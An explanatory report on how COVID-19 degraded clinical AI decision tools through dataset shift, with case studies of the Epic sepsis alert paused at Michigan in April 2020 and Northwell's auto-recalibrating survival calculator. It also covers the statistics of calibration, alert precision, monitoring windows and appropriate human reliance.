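# Keeping AI decision tools current in fast-changing crises, and adjusting how far people rely on them

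## How a crisis degrades a decision tool, and what it means to rely on one

A decision-support tool is software that takes the facts of a case and returns a prediction or a recommendation, while a person keeps the final decision. Hospitals use many such tools, including risk scores in emergency departments. A typical risk score uses a patient's age, temperature, oxygen level and blood results to estimate the probability that the patient will die within 28 days. A doctor considers that estimate along with everything else she can see and decides whether the patient needs an intensive-care bed. Public health agencies and weather services use forecasting models in much the same way.

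Developers build an AI decision tool by fitting a model to records of past cases, so the model reflects the patients, treatments and habits of the period those records cover. These usually change slowly, but in a pandemic they can change within weeks and make the tool less accurate. Developers then have to detect the loss of accuracy and choose a remedy, while users have to decide how far to follow a tool that earned its reputation under different conditions.

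### Covariate shift and concept drift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a model that was trained on elderly patients and is now used for younger ones. Its example of concept drift is a new clinical guideline that changes the label the same patient gets.

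COVID-19 caused both kinds of change. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes covariate shift among patients at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department, using a model that predicts which of them will need admission. When the pandemic arrived, attendances dropped, largely because fewer people walked in with wounds and similar injuries. Those who still came were older and more often needed admission. Such a change alone can make a model less accurate if the new mix contains more of the patients for whom its predictions were always weak.

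Treatment, vaccination and the virus itself all caused concept drift. In RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, 28-day mortality among ventilated patients was 41.4% under usual care and 29.3% with the steroid dexamethasone, according to the review *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*. A score fitted before dexamethasone would overestimate a ventilated patient's risk. Patients without respiratory failure did not benefit from the drug, so the size of the error would vary between patients. Similarly, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model fitted to pre-vaccination patients would dangerously overestimate deaths after vaccination.

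The symptoms of COVID-19 also changed. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, compared 4,990 people who caught COVID-19 while the Delta variant was dominant with 4,990 who caught it while Omicron was, matching them on age, sex and vaccine doses. Loss of smell fell from 52.7% of cases in the Delta group to 16.7% in the Omicron group. A symptom checker that relied on loss of smell would have missed many more infections after the change, even if its users had stayed the same.

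*Changes in in-hospital mortality in the first wave of COVID-19* (Docherty, Mulholland and colleagues, 2021) followed 63,972 adults in 247 British hospitals. Of those admitted between March 9 and April 26, 2020, 32.3% died within 28 days, compared with 16.4% of those admitted in the seven weeks from June 15. Later patients were less ill on arrival, but the change in case mix and severity accounted for only 10.2% of the fall. Changes in breathing support and steroid use accounted for 22.2%. The study could not explain the rest, but suggests smaller infecting doses and less crowded hospitals among the possible causes. For a risk score that uses only age, other illnesses and severity on arrival, nearly all of the fall would be concept drift, whatever its true cause, because patients with the same inputs had become less likely to die.

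### Discrimination and calibration

A crisis often damages only one of two properties a model needs, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks high-risk cases above low-risk ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). For a model that predicts death, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survives. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

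Suppose a score gives three groups of patients risks of 40%, 20% and 10%, and a better treatment then halves the true risks to 20%, 10% and 5%. The order is the same, so the AUROC barely changes, but every predicted probability is now twice what it should be. Doctors can still use the score to decide whom to see first, but a doctor who admits everyone scoring above 15% will admit the middle group, whose true risk is now 10%.

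*Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) tested a model fitted to 12,163 first-wave patients at 12 hospitals in the New York area on 2,137 second-wave patients at the same hospitals. Mortality had dropped from 21.0% to 10.1%. The AUC was still an adequate 0.77, but the predictions overstated the risk of death by about five percentage points on average. A Dutch model in the same study performed much better on Dutch patients, with an AUC of 0.82 and an average error of 0.8 percentage points. Both models included the date of admission and were calibrated to the death rate at the end of the first wave, but in New York this did not eliminate the overestimation.

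*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern across 15 clinical studies of models under dataset shift over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that checked it. Discrimination worsened in three of 12, and all three used data from a single medical centre. Calibration can also worsen when the death rate is steady. In a Barcelona cohort described in *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality*, mortality stayed near 20% through three waves, but the model's average prediction rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 1.11 to 0.83. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, a change that could be due to chance.

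A stable AUC is common but can't be assumed, because ranking does sometimes collapse. *Limitations of the Cough Sound-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis Artificial Intelligence Model* tested a tool that detects COVID-19 from recorded coughs. Its AUC was 0.83 for the Alpha variant, 0.77 for Delta and 0.55 for Omicron, which is barely better than chance. The sound of a cough apparently stopped being a sign of COVID-19, whereas age and low oxygen remained signs of danger throughout the pandemic.

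### The same alert at two levels of prevalence

Many tools show the user an alert but no probability. Two figures describe an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom it fires, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not fire. A doctor at the bedside most wants to know how often an alert is right (its positive predictive value, or precision), and neither figure measures this.

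When a condition becomes rarer, a smaller share of a tool's alerts are correct, even if the software and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 10% of 1,000 patients have the condition, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity fires for 80 of the 100 patients who have it and 90 of the 900 who do not, so 80 of 170 alerts (47%) are correct. If only 2% have it, the alert fires for 16 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without, so 16 of 114 alerts (14%) are correct.

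An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by the tool's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and starting odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. The tool's multiplier is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the condition is rarer in the second. The same arithmetic helps explain why the tool's ranking of patients can survive a crisis. If a condition becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it (Guan and colleagues call this label shift), every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

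*Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* re-tested a COVID-19 risk tool on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. Most measures declined only modestly, but positive predictive value (precision) fell further, probably because deaths and mechanical ventilation had become much less common. For the Southampton model, precision rose instead, because more of the people who came needed admission. A team tracking only precision would have concluded that the model was improving, but its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826 and it raised more false alarms among patients who went home.

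### What developers can do about it

Responses range from changing one setting to removing the tool. The amounts of data and time below are rough, and rare outcomes require more of both.

| Response | What changes | Data it needs | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | The score at which an alert fires | Recent alert counts and a sample of checked alerts | Hours to days |
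| Recalibrate | The output probabilities; the ranking stays | Hundreds of recent cases with known outcomes, or more | The wait for outcomes, then a short computation |
| Retrain | The model's internal parameters | Thousands of cases from after the change | Weeks to months, with testing |
| Replace | The whole model, often with new inputs | As for retraining, plus any new measurements and separate test data | Months |
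| Switch off | Users fall back on their own judgement | Good reason to doubt the tool | Minutes to days |

A higher threshold increases precision but causes more missed cases. If it gave the alert described above 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, then at 2% prevalence about 38% of alerts would be correct instead of 14%, but the alert would miss eight of the 20 patients with the condition instead of four.

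The simplest form of recalibration fits two numbers that shift and stretch the predictions, so it needs less data than retraining but cannot repair a bad ranking. Van Klaveren and colleagues found that it helped substantially for predicted deaths in New York but little in the Netherlands, where there was less to correct. For Dutch intensive-care admissions, it made the models less useful for decisions, probably because shifting and stretching the predictions could not fix the errors. Frequent recalibration is not a safe default either. On nine years of loan data, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) found that periodic recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it vary more from one period to the next.

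Retraining can restore the ranking if there is enough data from the new conditions. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes CALIPER, a procedure that looks for the earliest point after a shift when there is enough new data to retrain. Constant retraining may not be worth its cost. In the loan study, retraining on a rolling schedule gave an AUC of 0.661 at a cost of 45 units. A policy that acted only on signs of drift retrained once and recalibrated twice, and reached an AUC of 0.641 at a cost of 12 units.

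Hurried replacements have a poor record. Van Klaveren and colleagues note that researchers published more than 200 COVID-19 prediction models, almost all at high risk of bias. Switching a tool off needs the least evidence, but it also discards whatever the tool still gets right. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020.

The right response depends on the cause. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recommend recalibrating a tool when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it if that fails. When a new treatment arrives, they recommend retraining on patients who came after it. For a new disease or another shock, the choice between temporarily deactivating the tool and retraining it depends on what exactly has gone wrong. They also ask frontline staff to report when a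 tool's predictions become consistently too high or too low. For cases where the cause is unclear, Guo and colleagues describe a procedure that tries several updates on recent data and keeps the simplest one that performs about as well as the more complex ones.

Updating a tool on a fixed timetable is a weak substitute for checking how well it works. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on online advertisements. Calibration error was expected to grow with the days since training, but it rose and fell with no steady trend. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped where a model was miscalibrated, but sometimes did harm. Advertising is very different from medicine, but the finding is evidence against assuming that a tool's performance declines at an even rate.

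### Outcome delay

Almost every remedy in the table needs recent cases with known outcomes. Outcome delay is the time between a prediction and when anyone can tell whether it was correct. It lasts only as long as the patient's visit for the Southampton admission model, four weeks for a 28-day mortality score, and half a year for the model in *Admission Laboratory-Based Prediction of Six-Month Mortality After COVID-19 Hospitalization*. That model, too, kept its ability to rank later patients by risk while its calibration drifted. Someone also has to record the outcome. Docherty and colleagues included only patients admitted at least six weeks before the analysis.

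A team that checks a 28-day mortality score on June 1 using one month of patients has to use those who arrived between about April 4 and May 4, because later arrivals don't yet have complete outcomes. The evidence is therefore six weeks old on average. In the British first wave, the odds of death fell by about 35% every seven weeks. At that pace, even a perfectly executed recalibration on June 1 would overstate the odds of death by nearly 50%. Using the quick outcomes first would not solve the problem, because patients who die or go home within days are not typical of the rest.

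Developers can compare a tool's recent inputs and outputs with older ones without waiting for patients' outcomes. The comparison can reveal that the patients have changed, but it cannot show by itself that outcomes have changed for patients who look the same.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

While developers wait, users go on making decisions. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Trust and reliance often do not match. A nurse may distrust an alert and still follow it because the ward's protocol requires a response, and a doctor may trust a tool that she rarely opens. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore argue that questionnaires about trust do not show whether people use advice well.

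Over-reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is correct. Raees and Papangelis discuss a strict definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect in each case and act accordingly. Experimenters can score people against this standard because they know the correct answers. A clinician at the bedside does not, and a clinician who could always spot the wrong alerts would hardly need the tool. A workable definition is following the tool when it is currently more likely to be right than one's own judgement, and overriding it when it is not.

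Keeping a decision tool current matters most in a crisis. Suppose a tool used to be right in 85% of cases and a doctor in 75%, and she learned to follow it. If the pandemic lowers the tool's accuracy to 65% and the doctor's to 70%, following the tool now leads to five fewer correct decisions in every hundred than using her own judgment. The doctor's accuracy falls too because her experience comes from past patients, and in March 2020 hardly anyone had treated COVID-19 before, so the tool may still be more accurate than the doctor even after it gets worse.

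Where a tool fails also matters, because it seldom fails evenly. The re-test at six hospitals found that the tool's discrimination was generally consistent across groups of patients but poorer among the young, so a doctor there had reason to rely on it less for a 30-year-old than for a 70-year-old. The rule also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. If a missed infection can kill and a second look takes two minutes, an alert that is right 14% of the time may still deserve the second look.

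*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports from a series of experiments that misjudging an AI's competence can cause people to over-rely on it, while misjudging their own competence can cause them to under-rely on it. Teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the AI alone. How far these findings apply to hospitals is uncertain, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

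### How far back to look

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the tool's current accuracy, which developers also need to decide whether to update the tool. The estimate has to come from the most recent stretch of cases, called a window. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date.

If a tool is right with probability p, the standard error of its observed accuracy over n cases is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 80% accuracy, that is about 9 percentage points for 20 cases and about 3 points for 200. Over 20 cases, an unchanged tool can therefore easily score anywhere from the low 60s to the high 90s, and a real fall to 70% would be hard to tell from chance variation. Over 200 cases, the range narrows to roughly 74% to 86%. But a doctor who sees five such cases a week needs 40 weeks to reach 200, and by then the early cases may come from a different phase of the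 epidemic.

Large institutions have the same trouble with finer measures. Southampton's emergency department averaged nearly 1,500 attendances a week over the study, but Duckworth and colleagues could not detect a fall in weekly AUROC in the first weeks of March 2020, when the change in patients was already plain. Gross miscalibration shows sooner. If a score predicts 40 deaths among 200 patients and 20 die, the error is obvious without a sensitive test. Milder faults take far more data to detect. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), a test almost always caught a model with moderately exaggerated predictions after 2,000 patients. The 12 New York hospitals took four months to admit that many patients in the second wave. The same paper advises restarting the totals every month or quarter, because totals that run from the day of installation average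 the good period with the bad.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, put the trade-off into a formula. Let the true average change by at most Δ from one case to the next, and estimate it from the last k cases. Leaving constants aside, the error is at most about

(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k.

The left-hand term is the bias from old cases, which grows with the window, and the right-hand term is the noise, which shrinks with it. The best window length k is proportional to Δ to the power −2/3, so if the world changes eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long. If we replace the noise term with the standard error for an 80% accurate tool, the best window is about 160 cases for a drift of one point per hundred cases, and about 40 for a drift of eight points. The error bound doubles from about 5 points to about 9, so even with the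 best window, people are less certain in a fast crisis than in a slow one.

After a sudden break followed by calm, the right window is all the data since the break. But nobody knows the pace of change or the date of the break in advance. Han and colleagues therefore compare each longer window with the shorter ones inside it and penalise any disagreement too large to be noise. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) achieves a similar result without an explicit window.

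A developer can run such a procedure on a database. Most users have only their memory, and nobody has chosen how far back it reaches. A doctor who has had two good years with a tool may keep following it after it has stopped working. A colleague may give up on a working tool after three errors in a row, even though a tool that is steadily 80% accurate has roughly a 70% chance of producing at least one such run by luck over 200 cases.

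## The sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off in April 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to decide whether a sepsis alert was still useful, with about three weeks of its nurses' experience to go on. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's inflammatory response damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Doctors treat it with fluids and antibiotics, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common to many illnesses, so hospitals use software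 to look for it.

### How the alert works

Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression that multiplies values from a patient's record by weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The weights are fixed, so the same record would have produced the same score in 2018 and in April 2020.

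The score is meant to be the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh headed the Michigan committee that governs clinical AI. Epic suggested alerting staff at a score between 5 and 8. Michigan chose 6 and sent the alerts to nurses, among others. A threshold that low means accepting many false alarms from the start in the hope of catching sepsis early.

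### The pause

The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The committee made the decision after nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable".

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter by Finlayson, Singh and colleagues, attributes the shutdown to spurious alerts and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, since COVID-19 filled the wards with feverish patients whose infection was viral, but the letter does not measure the alert's accuracy. Four months later, Singh and a different group of colleagues published the alert counts and treated dataset shift as only one possible explanation.

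### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Those counts come from *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The team collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis, from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied Michigan's threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

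| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The study's main finding is that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. These figures come from two single weeks, one at each end of the comparison period, although the text describes them as comparing the three weeks before and after the first case. Two weeks later the rise had reached 58%. Michigan paused the alert in the fourth week, when the count was climbing fastest.

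The share of patients with an alert generally rose in larger hospitals, while the change varied much more among smaller ones. Wong and colleagues compare hospitals by size and do not report separate totals for the four systems, so their figures do not show whether alerts burdened Michigan's nurses more than New York's.

### How accurate the alert was before the pandemic

The alert performed poorly even before the pandemic. Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. When it fired, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.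 The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, and Epic's definition depended on the treatment patients received. These results came out in 2021, more than a year after the hospital paused the alert.

Kamran and colleagues then tested whether the model could find sepsis before a doctor did. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, a period that includes the first months of the pandemic. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also removed scores from after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

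One likely reason is that the model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted. But the task is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. The performance of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 on the same test.

### What the extra alerts could have been

Alerts can rise because the patients have changed, even if the model is as accurate as before. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many relatively healthy patients who rarely set off an alert. If that had been the only change, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The real figure was 21%, so about 410 alerts a day had another cause. A model that works properly should give sicker patients higher scores, and patients in the first wave were very ill. More than a quarter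 of those in hospital with COVID-19 went on to need intensive care or died.

The number of alerts alone is not enough to distinguish between the explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the 953 daily alerts were correct, or about 114. If all 410 additional alerts were false, the share of correct alerts would have fallen to 8%. If they were all correct, it would have risen to 38%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data are compatible with both extremes. Even if the share had stayed at 12%, staff would have had about 360 more false alarms a day.

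Reviewing the patients' records would help, but the definition of a correct alert also became less clear. Severe COVID-19 can itself meet the definition of sepsis because it is an infection that damages organs. An alert for such a patient may be correct but of little use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection, as Wong and colleagues point out. Researchers often identify sepsis in records by looking for antibiotics and cultures, so doctors who ordered these as a precaution for COVID-19 patients would have increased the number of recorded cases. The antibiotics could also have raised the scores.

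The best later evidence is a research letter by Lyons and colleagues (2023), covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. Kamran and colleagues cite it as showing that the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a collapse in the model's ability to rank patients by risk (discrimination), but it doesn't show whether the scores matched their actual risk (calibration). The letter also found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital in the first wave had become somewhat more like those hospitals. The extra alerts probably reflected both sicker patients and scores that ran too high, but nobody has established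 how much each contributed.

### Nurses notice, a committee acts

Finlayson and colleagues use the Michigan case to argue for dividing the work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians would watch for model outputs that conflict with their own judgement and consider whether their patients or practice have recently changed. The committee would make it easy to report concerns, tell the people who reported them what happened next, monitor the model's inputs and accuracy, and decide what to do.

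The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* expands on examples that show why neither a committee nor clinicians can do the job alone. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, because the new system stored identical measurements differently. A committee that hears about software changes in advance can check for this, whereas a doctor would see only odd predictions. In another, the time a laboratory test was ordered was a better predictor than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a ward starts ordering the same set of tests for every new patient, risk scores can rise although no patient is sicker, and the staff on that ward are the first to know that the routine has changed.

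In a third example, some studies found that radiologists became worse at spotting breast cancer when they used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want committees to monitor both a tool's accuracy and whether staff rely on it too much or too little.

At Michigan, the committee could act on the nurses' complaints within weeks because they required no outcome data. Measuring the alert's accuracy with confidence would have taken much longer. (Hospitals can also detect some changes automatically, as a later section describes.) But complaints can draw attention to false alarms without revealing missed cases of sepsis, which produce no alert to complain about. The model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic, but the hospital suspended it because of the number of alerts.

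### Switching off or carrying on

The case for switching off the alert rests largely on alert fatigue. Staff who receive too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, even to correct alerts. This under-reliance can make an alert less useful even after its accuracy recovers. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alerts should be correct to strike a reasonable balance, five times Michigan's figure. We don't know how much fatigue there was in April 2020, because the 24-hospital study counted alerts and did not observe how nurses responded.

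The pre-pandemic test gives a rough estimate of what a hospital gives up by pausing the alert. Of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, the model flagged 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly, or about 18 a month. It flagged roughly 690 hospitalizations a month in total. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each flag, that is 115 hours a month, or a little over six hours for each patient the alert might have helped.

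In a normal month, a chance to treat sepsis sooner may be worth six hours of nursing time. In April 2020 the alerts took up more time because there were more of them, and that time came out of the care of critically ill patients. The benefit is harder to judge. Many of the new alerts were probably for patients staff were already watching closely. But people still developed ordinary bacterial sepsis, and overstretched nurses were more likely than usual to miss it. The published accounts of the pause do not report what happened to those patients.

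Instead of pausing the alerts everywhere, Michigan could have raised the threshold from 6 to 8, which was still within Epic's recommended range, or kept the alerts only on wards without COVID-19 patients. If the model was still ranking patients about as well as before, a higher threshold would have removed alerts for the lowest-risk patients first. But it would also have missed more cases, and the committee could not have known in April 2020 whether the model was still ranking patients that well. The pause seems reasonable for an alert this weak, but the argument for it would be much less convincing if the tool had regularly found patients whom doctors had missed.

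The model kept running while the alerts were paused. Michigan has scores for all adult hospitalizations through December 2020, so Kamran and colleagues could include that year in their test. A hospital that keeps computing scores but doesn't show them to staff can check later whether the tool's performance has recovered, without adding to nurses' work.

### The alert's return and its replacement

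The alerts later came back, although Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model. In the university's article about the 24-hospital study, Singh said in the present tense that Michigan used a threshold of 6. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, reporting that Michigan used the original model for live alerts until a second version replaced it around November 2024. None of these sources gives the date of the return or mentions recalibration or retraining of the original model at Michigan. The hospital seems to have restored the same alert at the same threshold.

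Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees in place of a single set of weights, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with these results across the four:

| | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
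| Correct alerts, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Michigan had the lowest figures for version 2, with an AUROC of 0.82 and 13% of alerts correct. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. The burden on staff is still heavy, because across the four systems it took 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

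In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the original version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2. Mass General Brigham, one of the systems in the 24-hospital study, was more cautious about version 2 than many hospitals had been about the original. From March to August 2024, it ran version 2 in the background on 198,494 encounters before considering whether to show the scores to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues found no drift over those months, but the period included nothing comparable to the spring of 2020.

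Hospitals can now train the sepsis tool on their own data, an option the Michigan hospital did not have in April 2020, but collecting enough data takes months. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from five months of 2023. A hospital that started collecting five months of data when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020 would not have finished until August, well after the first wave had passed.

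## A COVID-19 survival calculator that checks and recalibrates itself

Mass General Brigham needed five months of data to train its sepsis tool. Recalibrating a tool takes data from fewer patients than training one, so a hospital can repeat it as conditions change. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) tested software that automatically recalibrates a COVID-19 survival calculator at Northwell Health, New York's largest health system. The software compares the calculator's predictions with recent patients' outcomes and recalibrates it when the average error exceeds three percentage points.

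### The calculator and its patients

The Northwell COVID-19 Survival (NOCOS) calculator estimates the probability that a newly admitted patient will be alive 28 days later. A press release from Northwell's research arm, the Feinstein Institutes' *AI Digital Tool Predicts Covid-19 Patient Prognosis* (2022), lists its five inputs as age and four blood measurements: urea nitrogen, lactate, albumin and red cell distribution width (how much the red blood cells vary in size). Hofstra University's guide for hospital staff, *The Northwell COVID-19 Survival (NOCOS) Calculator*, notes that staff can repeat the calculation daily. Repeating it applies the same formula to a patient's latest results, whereas recalibration changes the formula.

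The study covers 34,912 patients admitted to 12 hospitals between March 2, 2020 and April 3, 2022, with follow-up until May 1, 2022. Levy and colleagues fitted the model to 7,346 patients who arrived at 11 of the hospitals before April 23, 2020. They tested it on 1,889 patients from the same weeks at the twelfth, Long Island Jewish Hospital, and then on 25,677 later patients at all 12. Survival to 28 days was 77.0% in the two early groups combined and 89.1% in the later group.

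Outcome delay distorted the first version of the calculator, which Northwell released in April 2020. Its developers used patients discharged before April 23, which inadvertently favored people with short stays. For the 2022 study, they chose patients by admission date and followed all of them for 28 days.

### How the software decides when to update

The procedure works as follows:

1. The software takes a window of 2,000 consecutive patients and compares the calculator's predictions with their outcomes.
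2. It computes the integrated calibration index (ICI), a measure of average calibration error.
3. If the ICI is above 0.03, it fits a correction to those 2,000 patients. Otherwise it leaves the calculator as it is.
4. It applies the correction only to patients who arrive after the 28-day follow-up has ended.
5. It moves the window forward by 500 patients and starts again.

To compute the ICI, the software draws a smooth curve of observed survival against predicted survival. It then averages the gaps between each patient's prediction and the curve, counting gaps in either direction as positive. If the calculator gives a group of patients an 80% chance of survival and 90% of them survive, each contributes a gap of 0.10. An ICI of 0 means perfect calibration, and 0.03 means that predictions are off by three percentage points on average.

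With 2,000 patients and a death rate of about 11%, the standard error of the observed death rate is 0.7 percentage points, so an overall error of three points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 patients, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and false alarms would be more common.

Step 4 makes the test realistic. Levy and colleagues also ran a version in which the software learned each patient's outcome immediately, as some earlier research on updating had assumed, and found that this made the results look too good.

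The 25,677 later patients allow roughly 50 checks in two years, but the checks would not have been evenly spaced. The study's counts of patients and deaths give the following picture:

| Admission dates | Patients | 28-day survival | Average time to admit 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 to April 22, 2020 | 9,235 | 77.0% | 11 days |
| April 23, 2020 to mid-June 2021 | 15,774 | 87.9% | 53 days |
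| Mid-June to mid-December 2021 (Delta) | 3,475 | 90.3% | 105 days |
| Mid-December 2021 to April 3, 2022 (Omicron) | 6,428 | 91.5% | 34 days |

During the Delta months, a window took three and a half months to fill, and the software then waited another four weeks for the last outcomes. The oldest patients whose data went into an update had therefore arrived more than four months before anyone could use it. This delay did little harm at Northwell because survival was changing slowly by then. It would have been much more dangerous if a new variant had suddenly made the disease deadlier after a quiet summer, since the window would have consisted mostly of patients from before the change.

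Northwell could also pool data from 12 hospitals. Each admitted an average of about 2,140 COVID-19 patients in the two years after April 23, 2020, so a single hospital alone would have filled its window only once. Smaller hospitals would have to share data or accept a smaller, noisier window.

### The recalibration formula

Recalibration works on the logarithm of the odds, called the logit. For a probability p,

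logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The software replaces each old prediction with a new one using

logit(new) = a + b × logit(old).

The intercept, a, moves every patient's log-odds up or down by the same amount. The slope, b, spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions stay the same. The software estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to the patients in the window, with the old log-odds as the only input.

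At Northwell, survival rose from 77.0% in the early groups to 89.1% later. The odds of survival rose from 0.770/0.230 = 3.35 to 0.891/0.109 = 8.17, and their logarithms from 1.21 to 2.10, a difference of about 0.89. Setting a = 0.89 and b = 1 multiplies each patient's predicted odds by e^0.89, or about 2.4. For a patient with a predicted survival of 70%, the odds rise from 2.33 to 5.7, which gives a new prediction of 85%. A prediction of 95% rises only to 98% because it is already close to 100%.

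This calculation simplifies in two ways. If later patients were healthier on arrival, the old formula would already predict higher survival for them, and the intercept would need to move less. Also, when patients' risks differ widely, raising the average survival rate by a given amount takes a somewhat larger shift in each patient's log-odds than the calculation suggests. A regression on individual patients accounts for both effects.

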